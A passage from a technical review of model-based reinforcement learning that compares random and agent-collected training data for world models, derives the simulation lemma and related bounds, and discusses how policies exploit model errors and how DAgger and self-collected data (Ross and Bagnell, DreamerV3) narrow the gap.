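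Each test began with 64 real frames. Valevski and colleagues scored the next frame that the model generated, and also the frame it had reached after three seconds of open-loop prediction. Their main measure was peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), the logarithmic form of the mean squared error introduced earlier. Higher is better. At 20 decibels, a typical pixel is off by 10% of the full brightness range. A difference between two models translates into a ratio of their squared errors:

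$$\frac{\text{error of random-data model}}{\text{error of agent-data model}} = 10^{\,(\mathrm{PSNR}_{\text{agent}}-\mathrm{PSNR}_{\text{random}})/10}$$

To see where the difference came from, they also sorted 456 examples by hand by the player's distance from the starting position. The error ratios in the last column are calculated from the formula and are approximate because the scores are averages of decibel values.

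| Test | Trained on agent data | Trained on random data | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next frame, all recordings | 25.06 | 24.42 | 1.2 |
| After 3 seconds, all recordings | 19.02 | 16.84 | 1.7 |
| After 3 seconds, near the start | 20.94 | 20.20 | 1.2 |
| After 3 seconds, middle distance | 20.21 | 16.50 | 2.3 |
| After 3 seconds, far from the start | 17.51 | 15.39 | 1.6 |

Valevski and colleagues call the performance of the random-data model surprisingly good. It predicted the next frame almost as accurately as the model trained on the agent's play. This is a lenient test because consecutive frames of a game look much alike, so a model can copy most of the picture. Predicting three seconds ahead is harder because the player may turn a corner or open a door, and the model has to predict what is there.

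The difference between the models varied with distance from the start, as one would expect from a random walk. Near the start, where both agents had collected plenty of data, the difference was within the margin of error. At middle distances, which the trained agent reached far more often, the random-data model had more than twice the squared error of the other model. Far from the start, both models did badly, and even the trained agent never explored some parts of the game. Valevski and colleagues describe the difference there as slight, which fits the models' nearly equal scores (0.60 and 0.61, where lower is better) on a perceptual measure that compares images by the features a neural network detects in them. But in PSNR, the gap far from the start was nearly three times the gap near it.

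The agent data in this comparison range from random to skilled play, because Valevski and colleagues recorded the agent throughout its training, starting when it was untrained and acted at random. They also designed its reward to produce varied, human-like play, which may have helped the model trained on these data in a test on human play. The result therefore shows that this mixture beat random data alone. A model trained only on the finished agent's rollouts might have done worse than either.

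### Random moves in Sokoban

*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides another comparison, using language model agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In the paper's method, SPA, a language model first plays the game and writes down the current state, a plan, the state it expects next and its moves at each turn. A program then replaces the model's descriptions of the current and next states with the true ones. The model trains on these corrected records, which teaches it to predict the effects of moves, and then goes through ordinary reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps.

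Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested whether the source of the records mattered by replacing the language model's own moves with moves drawn at random from the four directions. The table gives success rates after reinforcement learning for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. All versions received the coordinates of the player, box and target as text.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Success in one attempt | At least one success in eight |
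|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| Own rollouts, 1 pass through the data | 29.2% | 52.7% |
| Own rollouts, 5 passes | 59.8% | 69.5% |
| Random rollouts, 1 pass | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Random rollouts, 5 passes | 20.2% | 50.0% |

Training on random rollouts gave much worse results than training on the language model's own, and worse than no such training at all. The language model was not an expert when it collected its data. It solved about 16% of the puzzles in one attempt before any training, but its moves were still more useful than random ones. One likely reason is that a Sokoban player can push boxes but not pull them, so a random player may soon push a box into a corner. The puzzle then can't be solved, and the rest of the episode contains no examples of useful play.

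But the drop is weaker evidence about world models than its size suggests. In SPA, the same network predicts the next state and chooses the moves, and it is trained to do both, so the network trained on random rollouts also learned to move at random. Every random record contained the same sentence in place of a plan, "I will push the box to the target", whatever move followed. Reinforcement learning therefore started from a network trained on bad moves and a meaningless plan, though its predictions of the next state may have been good.

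Other results suggest that the predictions do matter to SPA. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues hid the state descriptions during this training, the benefit disappeared. Training only on the state descriptions, without the moves and plans, could show whether random data also made the predictions worse. Testing both networks' predictions on the same moves could show this too. The published figures come from single training runs, although a drop from 59.8% to 20.2% is probably too large to be chance.

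### Which tasks suit random data

Random data work best when the important events happen close to where episodes begin, or come to the agent as the fireballs do. It also helps if one bad move doesn't spoil the rest of the episode. Distance from the starting point matters less if a simulator can start episodes in random states.

Random data works badly when progress depends on a long run of correct choices. Suppose a door opens only if the agent begins an episode with one particular sequence of moves, and there are four possible moves at each step. A sequence of six has a 1 in 4,096 chance, so it would occur in two or three of 10,000 random episodes. A sequence of ten has a chance of about one in a million, so 10,000 episodes would almost certainly not contain it, and the model would have no data about anything behind the door.

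Random actions can also create misleading correlations. *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators* (2022) gives an example from traffic control, where the agent operates the lights and a learned model predicts when cars will enter the simulated area. A random policy works the lights badly and often causes traffic jams. Cars queue back along the incoming lanes, so the state of the lights becomes correlated with whether cars are present at the entry points. The model might rely on this correlation, which would give good predictions at the start of the agent's training but could make them very inaccurate once a better policy has cleared the jams. In the cart example, random pushes removed the false link, but here the link is between two parts of the situation, and random actions help produce it.

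### Why a mixture often does better

Skilled rollouts contain few mistakes and random ones seldom get far from the start, so each can fill gaps in the other.

In *NeuralOS* (2025), random data corrected a fault caused by purposeful data. NeuralOS is a neural network that generates the screen of a desktop computer in response to mouse movements and key presses. Its developers collected data with an AI agent that systematically opened menus and programs. A model trained only on these data learned that a window closes when the cursor moves to its close button, even without a click. The agent presumably almost always clicked after moving there, so the movement predicted the closing as well as the click did.

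The developers added random mouse and keyboard input, in which the cursor can pass over a close button without clicking it. Their final dataset had 2,000 recordings from the agent (about 17 hours) and 120,000 random ones (about 1,000 hours), each 30 seconds long. They also had to make the random input less random, so they moved the cursor along smooth curves and deliberately inserted double-clicks, which are rare when every click is independent. The developers described the improvement only qualitatively, so we can't tell how much of it a smaller amount of random data would have achieved.

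Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, used a much smaller share of random data. The dissertation is mainly about changes in the environment, but one part concerns a change of policy. Balloch trained Dreamer-type world models on demonstrations of 90 tasks in which a robot arm picks up an object and puts it somewhere else. Each task had 50 expert demonstrations, to which Balloch added 10 random rollouts of about the same length, so roughly one rollout in six was random.

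The random rollouts were meant to keep the model from overfitting to good actions. A model trained only on expert data may predict a good outcome even for a bad action. This matters when an agent starts to practise with the model, because its first attempts are clumsy and stay near the starting position. Balloch acknowledges that ten random rollouts cover very little of what a robot arm can do, but they cover the area where those first attempts happen. The argument is sound, but the main results compare different model designs, so they do not isolate the effect of the random rollouts.

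Hansen and Wang's experiment in adapting a model to new tasks provides better evidence for mixtures. Training on the combined rollouts beat training on expert data or random data alone in both tests. Only human data alone did better, and only when the model was tested on human play. A mixture is therefore a good choice when the future policy is unknown. If the policy is known and its data are available, training on those data alone may be better.

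How the behaviours are mixed also matters. Suppose that half the rollouts in the corridor come from the task agent and half from a random agent, with 100 steps in each. The data then include "right" in every cell, but "left" almost only in the cells near the start. Changing the proportions would not fill that gap, because neither agent ever steps left in cell 80, for example. Combining the two agents within an episode would help more. If the task agent walks for a random number of steps between 0 and 99 and the random agent then takes over for 20 steps, 1,000 episodes contain about 100 steps to the left in nearly every cell. This takes some 70,000 steps, fewer than the 100,000 in 1,000 purely random episodes, which would almost never get past cell 50.

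An agent naturally produces some data of this kind as it gradually learns, because a half-trained agent gets part of the way and then makes mistakes. That may be one reason the recordings of GameNGen's agent, from its first random steps to its most skilled play, were such good training data at middle distances.

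## When does the gap harm the agent itself?

An agent that only ever walks right along the corridor is not harmed if its world model is wrong about walking left. One might therefore argue that an agent needs accurate predictions only where it goes, so a large error on a random agent's rollouts does it no harm. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues partly agree. In system identification, engineers try to cover all of a system's states and actions so that one model will serve any task. A learning agent's data is narrower, but Lambert and colleagues do not consider this an immediate problem, because researchers rarely test how well the agent's model generalizes.

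The objection is correct for an agent with a fixed policy, and a standard theorem makes it precise. The objection fails when the agent uses the model to choose a different policy.

### The simulation lemma

Let $J(\pi)$ be the return that policy $\pi$ earns on average in the real environment, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$, and let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the return the model predicts for it. Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and the model knows the reward rule. The total-variation distance (TV) between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. The simulation lemma states that

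$$\big|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\;\mathrm{TV}\!\left(T(\cdot\mid s,a),\,\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)\right)$$

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give a short proof. Write $V(s)$ for the real value of state $s$ under $\pi$ and $\hat V(s)$ for its value in the model. Each equals the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The rewards are the same in both, so they cancel when one value is subtracted from the other. Adding and subtracting the average of $\hat V$ over the real next states gives

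$$V(s)-\hat V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\big[V(s')-\hat V(s')\big] + e(s,a)\Big], \qquad e(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}[\hat V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T}[\hat V(s')]$$

The first term on the right is the original difference one step later, in the real environment. Substituting the equation into itself again and again leaves only a discounted sum of the one-step errors $e$ along real rollouts:

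$$J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s,a)\,e(s,a)$$

Values in the model lie between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so $e(s,a)$ can't exceed that range times the total-variation distance. This gives the lemma.

The weights $d^\pi$ come from the policy's own visits in the real environment. Suppose a corridor model predicts a step to the right whatever the action. It has zero error under the weights of the task agent, which never chooses "left", so it predicts that agent's return exactly. Its mistakes about "left" don't affect the bound.

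### A new policy and old data

When the model predicts the return of a policy other than the one that collected its training data, its average error can be up to $c$ times its average error on that data, where $c$ is the largest ratio of new to old visitation frequencies (the density ratio). The bound on the error in the predicted return grows by the same factor.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, returns range from 0 to 100. If the average total-variation error on the training data is 0.001, the predicted return for the policy that supplied the data is off by at most 9.9. For a new policy with $c = 5$, the limit is 49.5. With $c = 20$ it is 198, which is useless because a prediction in this range can't be off by more than 100. If the new policy does anything absent from the data, $c$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

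The bound is uninformative when $c$ times the training error exceeds $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, or about 0.01 in this example. Training rarely guarantees an error this small. The usual loss reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and an average divergence of $D$ guarantees only that the average total-variation error is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. Even a divergence of 0.0002 therefore allows an error of 0.01, which gives a bound of 99 out of a possible 100.

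Part of the looseness comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it lets the model misplace the same share of probability at every step, even after there is none left to misplace. If the error is at most $\delta$ in every state and rewards lie between 0 and 1, they prove that

$$\big|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

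and that no smaller bound holds in general. With $\delta = 0.02$ and $\gamma=0.99$ this gives 66, where the original lemma gives 198. But it requires a limit on the error in every state, which a model trained on one agent's rollouts may not have.

Another way to measure the change of policy is to compare action probabilities state by state. *When to Trust Your Model* does this with $\epsilon_\pi$, the largest total-variation distance between the old and new policies' actions in any state. If $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error on the old policy's data, the real return can fall below the predicted one by at most

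$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big(\gamma\,\epsilon_m+2\,\epsilon_\pi\big)$$

This limit is finite even when $c$ is infinite, but it is no more useful in the example. It is 400 for a model with no error on the old data and a policy that differs by 1%. The formula assumes that the model does not generalize to new actions at all, but *When to Trust Your Model* found that error rises more slowly than the formula implies when a model is trained on plenty of data.

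For continuous states, total variation is often the wrong measure. If the cart moves to 1.400 and the model predicts exactly 1.401, the two outcomes do not overlap, so the total variation is 1, its maximum. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, shows that ordinary distance is enough if values in the model change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The error in predicted return is then at most $\gamma L/(1-\gamma)$ times the average distance, which is 0.099 here with $L = 1$. The bound doesn't help where a tiny difference in state matters a lot, as when a robot arm either just touches a block or just misses it.

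### Searching for a better policy

The lemma takes the policy as given. An agent that plans or trains inside its model selects a policy because the model predicts a high return for it. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in reality and $\hat\pi$ the best one according to the model. Since the model rates $\hat\pi$ at least as highly as $\pi^*$, Lobel and Parr obtain

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big|J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big|+\big|J(\hat\pi)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big|$$

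So the model has to be accurate about both policies, even though its training data may have come from neither. If it predicts too low a return for $\pi^*$, the agent avoids the states $\pi^*$ would reach, and its later rollouts may never reveal the mistake.

Overestimates cause a different kind of harm because the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value. Suppose it compares 100 unfamiliar plans, each really worth 10, and the model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The highest estimate will be about 15. If there is also a familiar plan worth 12, which the model values correctly, the agent will almost certainly choose a plan worth 10 instead, even though the model's errors average zero. Searching more plans makes this worse because the largest overestimate tends to grow with the number of candidates.

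*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some policy $\pi$ above a policy $\pi'$ that earns more in reality. The paper proves that if the agent can choose any small adjustment to the action probabilities of some policy, the model is exploitable unless it ranks all the available policies exactly as the environment does, or either the model or the environment rates them all equally. In outline, if some small adjustment raises the predicted return and lowers the real one, the model ranks the policies before and after it in the wrong order. If no such adjustment exists anywhere, the two rankings must be the same.

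This is less alarming than it sounds, because the inversion may be tiny and a learning algorithm may never find it. The same paper also bounds the inversion's size. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a model whose error is at most $\delta$ for every state and action, a simple version of the bound limits the inversion to about $100\,\delta$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $10{,}000\,\delta$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. With $\delta = 0.001$, that is 1% of the highest possible return at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10% at $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent with an inaccurate model is therefore safer if it plans over a short horizon. For the corridor model that is wrong about "left", though, $\delta$ is 1, so the bound is of no use.

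### One cycle of exploitation

Ha and Schmidhuber saw the whole process in Take Cover, the fireball game, where the controller trained entirely inside a model of random play.

1. The model made a wrong prediction. If the agent moved in certain ways, the modelled monsters never fired during some rollouts, and in others the fireballs went out after the monsters had fired them.
2. The policy changed to take advantage of this. The training method tried many slightly different controllers and favoured those that survived longest in the model, so it favoured movements that triggered the fault.
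3. The new policy led to unfamiliar states. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually fails because it visits states away from the training data, where the model is wrong.
4. In the real game, the trick failed. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes in retelling the case, the real game has no way to extinguish a fireball.

If the agent then records what happened and retrains the model on it, the error may disappear, and the search will find another one. With fixed data, the error remains.

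A controller can also fail without seeking out a fault in the model. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the same work, reports that when the researchers made the model's predictions almost deterministic, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Policies got a perfect score of 2,100 most of the time in the model but did worse than random play in the real game. Every policy looked equally good in the model, and nothing rewarded dodging.

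### How often it happens

Dann and colleagues tested the objection almost directly. They let SAC, a standard agent without a world model, collect a million steps on each of four simulated control tasks, and fitted a simulator to its data in the usual way. They then trained a new policy from scratch only in the simulator. In the original environment, the new policy earned a meaningful reward at balancing a pole, but not at swinging up a pole on a cart, a pendulum or a two-jointed arm. On those three tasks, a simulator fitted to data from one agent learning the task was not enough to train another agent on the same task.

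When the data instead came from a policy that sought out the simulator's errors, new policies came close to the best possible return on all four tasks. That simulator also used a different training loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

Other experiments found little exploitation. The algorithm in *When to Trust Your Model* generates only short rollouts, between 1 and 15 steps in the one-legged Hopper task, and starts each one from a real state in the replay buffer. It also keeps collecting real data and retraining the model. In Hopper, the model's predicted returns for a trained policy correlated closely with the real ones, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate returns. If the policy had been exploiting the model, the predictions would probably have been too high. *When to Trust Your Model* attributes the lack of exploitation to the short rollouts,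 which give a policy few steps in which to take advantage of a model error. In Dann and colleagues' test, the simulator had to supply all of a new policy's experience, without restarts from real states or corrections from new data.

### Errors over many steps

In the simulation lemma, one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ counts the steps at which the model can make an error, and the other is the maximum return that an error can affect afterwards. The bound has to cover the worst case because an open-loop prediction continues from the model's last predicted state, even if that state does not exist in the real environment.

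Lobel and Parr show that if a model's error is at most $\delta$ at each step, the real and predicted distributions still share at least $(1-\delta)^t$ of their probability after $t$ steps. With an error of 1%, this guaranteed overlap falls to 90% after 10 steps, 37% after 100 and under 1% after 500. But a model trained on one agent's rollouts may have an error of 1% only on familiar states. After its first mistake, it may be predicting from an unfamiliar state, where its error is larger. A longer prediction gives the model more chances to reach such states, and its larger errors there make later steps less accurate too.

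In Hopper, the model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. Rollouts shorter than 200 steps trained better policies, and single-step rollouts retained much of the benefit. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the short rollouts in such methods, often below 10 steps, to the squared factor in the lemma.

Jiang disputes the common view that compounding error is a special weakness of learned models. As a share of the highest possible return, the lemma's error grows only in proportion to the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, about the best that any method learning from single transitions can do. Jiang suggests that the real cause is often the one-step loss. Many models make a single prediction and minimize squared error. If a ball is equally likely to bounce left or right, the prediction that minimizes this error shows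 a faint ball on each side. The model's next prediction then starts from an image that never occurs in the game. This can happen on the agent's own rollouts too, so a model's failure at long predictions is not in itself evidence of a policy gap.

### Lower error without higher reward

Even on familiar states, a more accurate model may lead to worse decisions. Suppose plan A is worth 10 and plan B is worth 9. If the model estimates their values at 13 and 12, the agent picks the right plan even though both estimates are off by 3. If the estimates are 9.4 and 9.6, they are off by only 0.6, but the agent picks the wrong plan. Lambert and colleagues use the term *objective mismatch* for the general problem that a model is trained to predict the next state, while the agent uses it to earn reward.

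They trained 1,000 models of a pole on a cart and 2,400 of a running robot, and compared the probability each model assigned to recorded transitions with the reward a planner earned using that model. Better predictions tended to go with higher reward on data from expert rollouts, but there was no clear relationship on data spread over the whole state space. This partly supports the objection, because accuracy in places the agent never visits is a poor guide to its performance.

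Accuracy on the agent's own data did not guarantee a high reward either. Lambert and colleagues took a cart model that yielded a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making its predictions on own-policy data less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while the model's score on that data rose slightly. Ordinary training does not search for such changes, but its loss does not rule them out.

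Lambert and colleagues also tried giving more weight to transitions near an expert's path, which helped the planner when data were scarce. Performance declined when they trained only on points very close to the path, because the planner's actions were partly random and sometimes took the cart off it. They conclude that a model should be most accurate along the useful path while still covering nearby states.

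*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites studies in which further gains in model accuracy added less and less to performance. Some methods, such as MuZero, respond to the mismatch by training the model on rewards instead of states, but Jiang shows that this can fail as well. In one of his examples, the real environment returns to the same state after every move, and only the last move affects the reward. A wrong model predicts a reward of 100 if every move in the episode is to the right. Random data cover every state and action well, with a density ratio of at most 2, but a 20-move episode consists entirely of moves to the right only about once in a million. A loss on predicted rewards would therefore almost never reveal the error, whereas a loss on predicted states would reveal it immediately.

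### Which uses suffer most

How much the gap matters depends on how far the policies of interest are from the data and whether anyone uses the model to search among those policies.

| Use of the model | What it has to predict | Does a search favour its errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting with a settled policy | the current policy and small departures from it | hardly |
| Improving that policy | the current policy and similar ones | yes |
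| Learning a new task | policies that may be very different | yes |
| Evaluating another agent's policy | that agent's behaviour | only if someone picks the best of many |
| Serving as a simulator for people | whatever people choose to do | not usually |

The gap matters least for a settled policy. Balloch considers it tolerable for a model to overfit to the agent's own data if the agent has a single task and the environment doesn't change. The tests on DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 showed that some agents earn high rewards even with models that predict poorly on the agents' own rollouts. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that a policy trained in a faulty model can retain biases from its imagined experience even if it no longer uses the model.

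Improving a policy is riskier, because each improvement moves it away from the old data. *WoVR* (2026) trains robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, using a model that generates video. Such a model may show a task succeeding when the robot's actions would really have failed, and training on these false successes rewards the policy for exploiting the model. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds that the training signal becomes distorted as the policy drifts. With safeguards against both problems, WoVR improved policies on real robots, so the danger is manageable in at least some cases.

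A new task may require behaviour that never occurred in the old one. For example, the model trained on expert block-pushing failed when the agent had to avoid the block. Dann and colleagues' result suggests that the gap can be just as serious for a new agent learning the old task, because an agent that is still learning visits many states that a skilled agent avoids.

Evaluating another agent's policy involves no search, so the simulation lemma applies directly, with the density ratio between that policy and the data. The main danger is that the policy fails in ways the data don't contain. A model trained mostly on successful rollouts might then predict success for a bad policy. *WoVR+* (2026) treats the reliability of its model's policy evaluations as a separate question from the quality of the generated video, and tests it on real robots. If a developer uses the model to choose the best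 of many candidate policies, the choice again favours policies that the model overrates.

A simulator that people use must handle the widest range of behaviour, because users may do things just to see what happens. They expect it to respond correctly to whatever they try, so errors like those in the learned Atari games and the early NeuralOS model defeat its purpose, even though they don't reduce any agent's reward.

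## Can the agent close the gap by collecting more of its own data?

When an agent's policy has moved away from its old data, the agent can collect new rollouts in the real environment, add them to its training set and refit its world model. Many agents do this throughout training. Theory and experiments indicate that it helps the agent at its own task. But the new data comes only from states the agent's policy reaches, so the model may not get better at predicting a random agent's rollouts.

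Ross and Bagnell proved a guarantee for having the agent collect more of its own data, and they tested the method on a simulated helicopter. Chen and colleagues studied the same approach in DreamerV3 by training agents that could not collect their own data, then letting them collect a small amount.

### One batch of data

Ross and Bagnell first analyse a procedure they call Batch, in which the agent collects data only once. The agent draws state-action pairs from a fixed exploration distribution $\nu$, records the state that follows each pair, fits a model to this data and plans a policy in the model. The distribution might come from an expert's behaviour, from noise around a desired path, or from a simulator that can start in any state.

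Call the resulting policy $\hat\pi$, and let $\pi'$ be any policy that we would like it to match. Let $\epsilon_\nu$ be the model's average total-variation error under $\nu$, and let $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ be the amount by which $\pi'$ beats $\hat\pi$ inside the model, which a perfect planner keeps at zero or below. Write $H=\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ for the factor in the simulation lemma. Ross and Bagnell work with costs, but for rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$ their bound becomes

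$$J(\pi')-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{plan}}+\big(c_\nu^{\hat\pi}+c_\nu^{\pi'}\big)\,H\,\epsilon_\nu$$

Here $c_\nu^{\pi}$ is the density ratio between $\pi$ and $\nu$. Applying the simulation lemma to both policies gives the bound.

The ratio $c_\nu^{\pi'}$ is large if the data contain little of what a good policy does. No method can avoid this term, because an agent can't be expected to match behaviour it has hardly any data about. The ratio $c_\nu^{\hat\pi}$ measures the mismatch between the data and the policy the agent ends up with, which nobody knows before collecting the data. Ross and Bagnell call this term the major drawback of Batch. They expect it to be large in practice, because a planner tends to favour regions where the model is too optimistic for lack of data. They also construct examples in which the loss equals the bound.

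One response is to spread the data evenly over all state-action pairs. The corridor has 200 pairs, so each would make up 1/200 of the data. The ratio for the task agent would be 2, because none of its pairs has a weight above 1/100. For a policy that pushes against the wall in cell 0 forever, the ratio would be 200. The worst case therefore grows with the size of the environment. If the data come from an existing policy instead, the ratio can be infinite, and the new policy can be arbitrarily worse than the one that supplied the data.

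A larger batch from the same distribution doesn't remove the modelling error, and both ratios still multiply it.

### Half from the current policy, half from a fixed source

To remove the ratio $c_\nu^{\hat\pi}$, Ross and Bagnell adapt DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm for imitating an expert. Their version works as follows:

1. Start with an initial guess at the model and plan a policy in it.
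2. For half of the new samples, run the current policy in the real environment. After each step, stop with probability $1-\gamma$, and record the last transition.
3. For the other half, draw a state-action pair from the exploration distribution $\nu$ and record what follows.
4. Add the new transitions to all the earlier ones and refit the model.
5. Plan a new policy in the refitted model and return to step 2.

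The random stopping in step 2 makes each recorded pair a sample from the policy's discounted visitation distribution. With $\gamma=0.99$, each sample takes 100 steps on average.

After $N$ rounds, the agent can keep the best of its policies or choose one at random at the start of each episode, and the guarantee covers both options. Ross and Bagnell report that the last policy often does equally well, but they guarantee this only if the policies settle into similar behaviour.

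The mismatch disappears for a simple reason. Let $e_n(d)$ be the average error of the $n$th model under a distribution $d$, and let $\pi_n$ be the policy planned in that model. The new data come from the mixture $\rho_n=\tfrac12\nu+\tfrac12 d^{\pi_n}$. Applying the simulation lemma to $\pi_n$ and $\pi'$, and leaving out the planning error, gives

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi_n)\;\le\; H\big[e_n(d^{\pi_n})+c_\nu^{\pi'}e_n(\nu)\big]\;\le\; H\,c_\nu^{\pi'}\big[e_n(d^{\pi_n})+e_n(\nu)\big]\;=\;2\,c_\nu^{\pi'}H\,e_n(\rho_n)$$

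The second inequality holds because a density ratio is never below 1. The current policy supplies half of the new data, so its errors count directly and need not be estimated from data collected elsewhere. Averaging over the rounds gives the bound for DAgger, which contains $c_\nu^{\pi'}$ but not $c_\nu^{\hat\pi}$.

The DAgger bound can be much smaller than the Batch bound. Suppose an environment has 200 state-action pairs, $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, with $\nu$ uniform and $c_\nu^{\pi'}=2$. If the average error is 0.0001, the worst-case Batch bound is about 200, although no policy's return can exceed 100, and the DAgger bound is about 4. This comparison assumes the same average error for both bounds, but they average over different data.

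The agent plans $\pi_n$ before it has seen the data that $\pi_n$ will collect, so the model may be badly wrong about that data. Ross and Bagnell handle this with a "no-regret" learning algorithm, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight as the number of rounds $N$ grows. Refitting to all the data so far has this property for many common losses, and the gap between the two average losses typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

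With enough rounds and good planning, the agent either finds a good policy or discovers that no available model fits the combined data well, in which case it needs a better class of models. Batch doesn't guarantee this, because its model can have a low training error and still lead to a bad policy.

### Why the split stays even

Earlier methods also alternated between planning and collecting data. In Abbeel and Ng's method, the data comes from an expert in the first round and from the learned policies after that. If every round adds the same amount of data, the expert's share falls to 1% after 100 rounds.

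Training mostly on the learned policies' data does little harm if the model can fit all the data at once. If it can't, the lowest average error may come from a model that fits the learned policies' data well and the expert's data poorly. The agent may then end up with a mediocre policy because its model is wrong about the better one. Ross and Bagnell therefore call an even balance between the two sources of data crucial.

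If exploration supplies a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, up to a half, the factor $2\,c_\nu^{\pi'}$ in the derivation above becomes $c_\nu^{\pi'}/\alpha$. With 1% exploration data, this factor is fifty times larger than with an even split, for the same average error.

The best exploration data also differ between the two methods. Batch often does best with a uniform distribution, because its model has to be accurate for any policy the planner might choose. DAgger needs exploration data mainly to cover the states a good policy would visit, so Ross and Bagnell recommend collecting data there, for example by recording an expert.

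### Learning to fly a simulated helicopter

Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a helicopter simulator with a 21-dimensional state and 4 control dimensions. The agent had to learn to hover and to fly a "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter circles a vertical axis with its nose pointing inwards. They tested hovering with immediate controls and with controls delayed by one step. The model received only the current state, so it could not represent the delayed system exactly. The delayed task was therefore a good test of the guarantee, which holds even when the true system is not among the available models.

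The experiments compared three sources of exploration data: states and actions scattered around the desired path, an expert controller, and the same expert with noise added to its controls. DAgger and Batch used each source in turn. For hovering, every method collected 100 transitions per round, for 50 rounds without a delay and 100 rounds with one. For the funnel, every method collected 500 transitions per round for 100 rounds. The results are averages over 20 repetitions.

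In both hovering tests, DAgger achieved lower costs than Batch with all three sources and converged faster. Batch eventually did well with only one source in each test. In the funnel, DAgger again did well with every source, unlike Batch. Abbeel and Ng's method improved at first, then plateaued in hovering and made only small gains in the funnel. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of expert data after the first round.

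In hovering, DAgger eventually did better than the expert too. The expert's controller relied on a linear approximation that was accurate only near the hovering position, but noise and delay often pushed the helicopter further away. DAgger fitted its linear model to the states its own policy visited, so the model suited the task better.

The experiments used linear models and measured how well the policies flew. They show that data from the learned policies led to better control, but they don't show how well the models predicted flights by other policies.

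### Three agents and one agent's data

Chen and colleagues asked how much DreamerV3 depends on collecting its own data. They used 31 tasks: nine simulated control tasks in two versions each (one with true states and one with images), eight robot-arm tasks and five small arcade games. In each task they compared three agents:

- The active agent collects its own data and trains on them as usual.
- The passive agent trains on the active agent's final replay buffer and adds nothing to it.
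- The tandem agent receives exactly the same training batches as the active agent, in the same order.

The passive and tandem agents start from different random weights. Every agent trains for the equivalent of a million environment steps, and most results are averages over three runs.

This is a demanding comparison because the buffer contains the active agent's whole history, from early mistakes to skilled play. The passive and tandem agents still generally scored lower, the tandem agents especially, and their models had a higher loss on the paths they took in tests. This suggests that good coverage of the active agent's behaviour is not enough. In a few tasks the passive agent learned faster at first because it had successful rollouts from the start, but its performance was often less stable later.

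A maze task shows what went wrong. A ball had to roll from one corner to the opposite one, and only the active agent solved it. Chen and colleagues counted how often the places along each agent's final path appeared in the replay buffer.

| Agent | Solved the maze? | Median visits in the buffer to places on its path |
|---|---|---|
| Active | yes | 650 |
| Passive | no | 54.5 |
| Tandem | no | 37 |

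The offline agents began moving in a poor direction while they were still in familiar regions where their models were accurate, which suggests that training inside the models had already damaged their policies. Once they reached unfamiliar regions, the models' errors made their next actions worse. At one point, the passive agent's model reconstructed an image with the ball near the goal when the real ball was still far away.

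Chen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of self-correction. When the active agent's policy exploits an error in the model, the agent goes where the model predicted a high reward, and the data it collects there correct the error. A passive agent gets no such data, so it can make the same mistake throughout training. Consistent with this explanation, the passive and tandem agents often predicted high returns for episodes in which they earned little.

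### Sharing the active agent's model

An offline agent can go wrong because of its policy as well as its world model. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues gave a tandem agent a copy of the active agent's model at every training step. The two agents differed only in their policies, which had started from different random weights.

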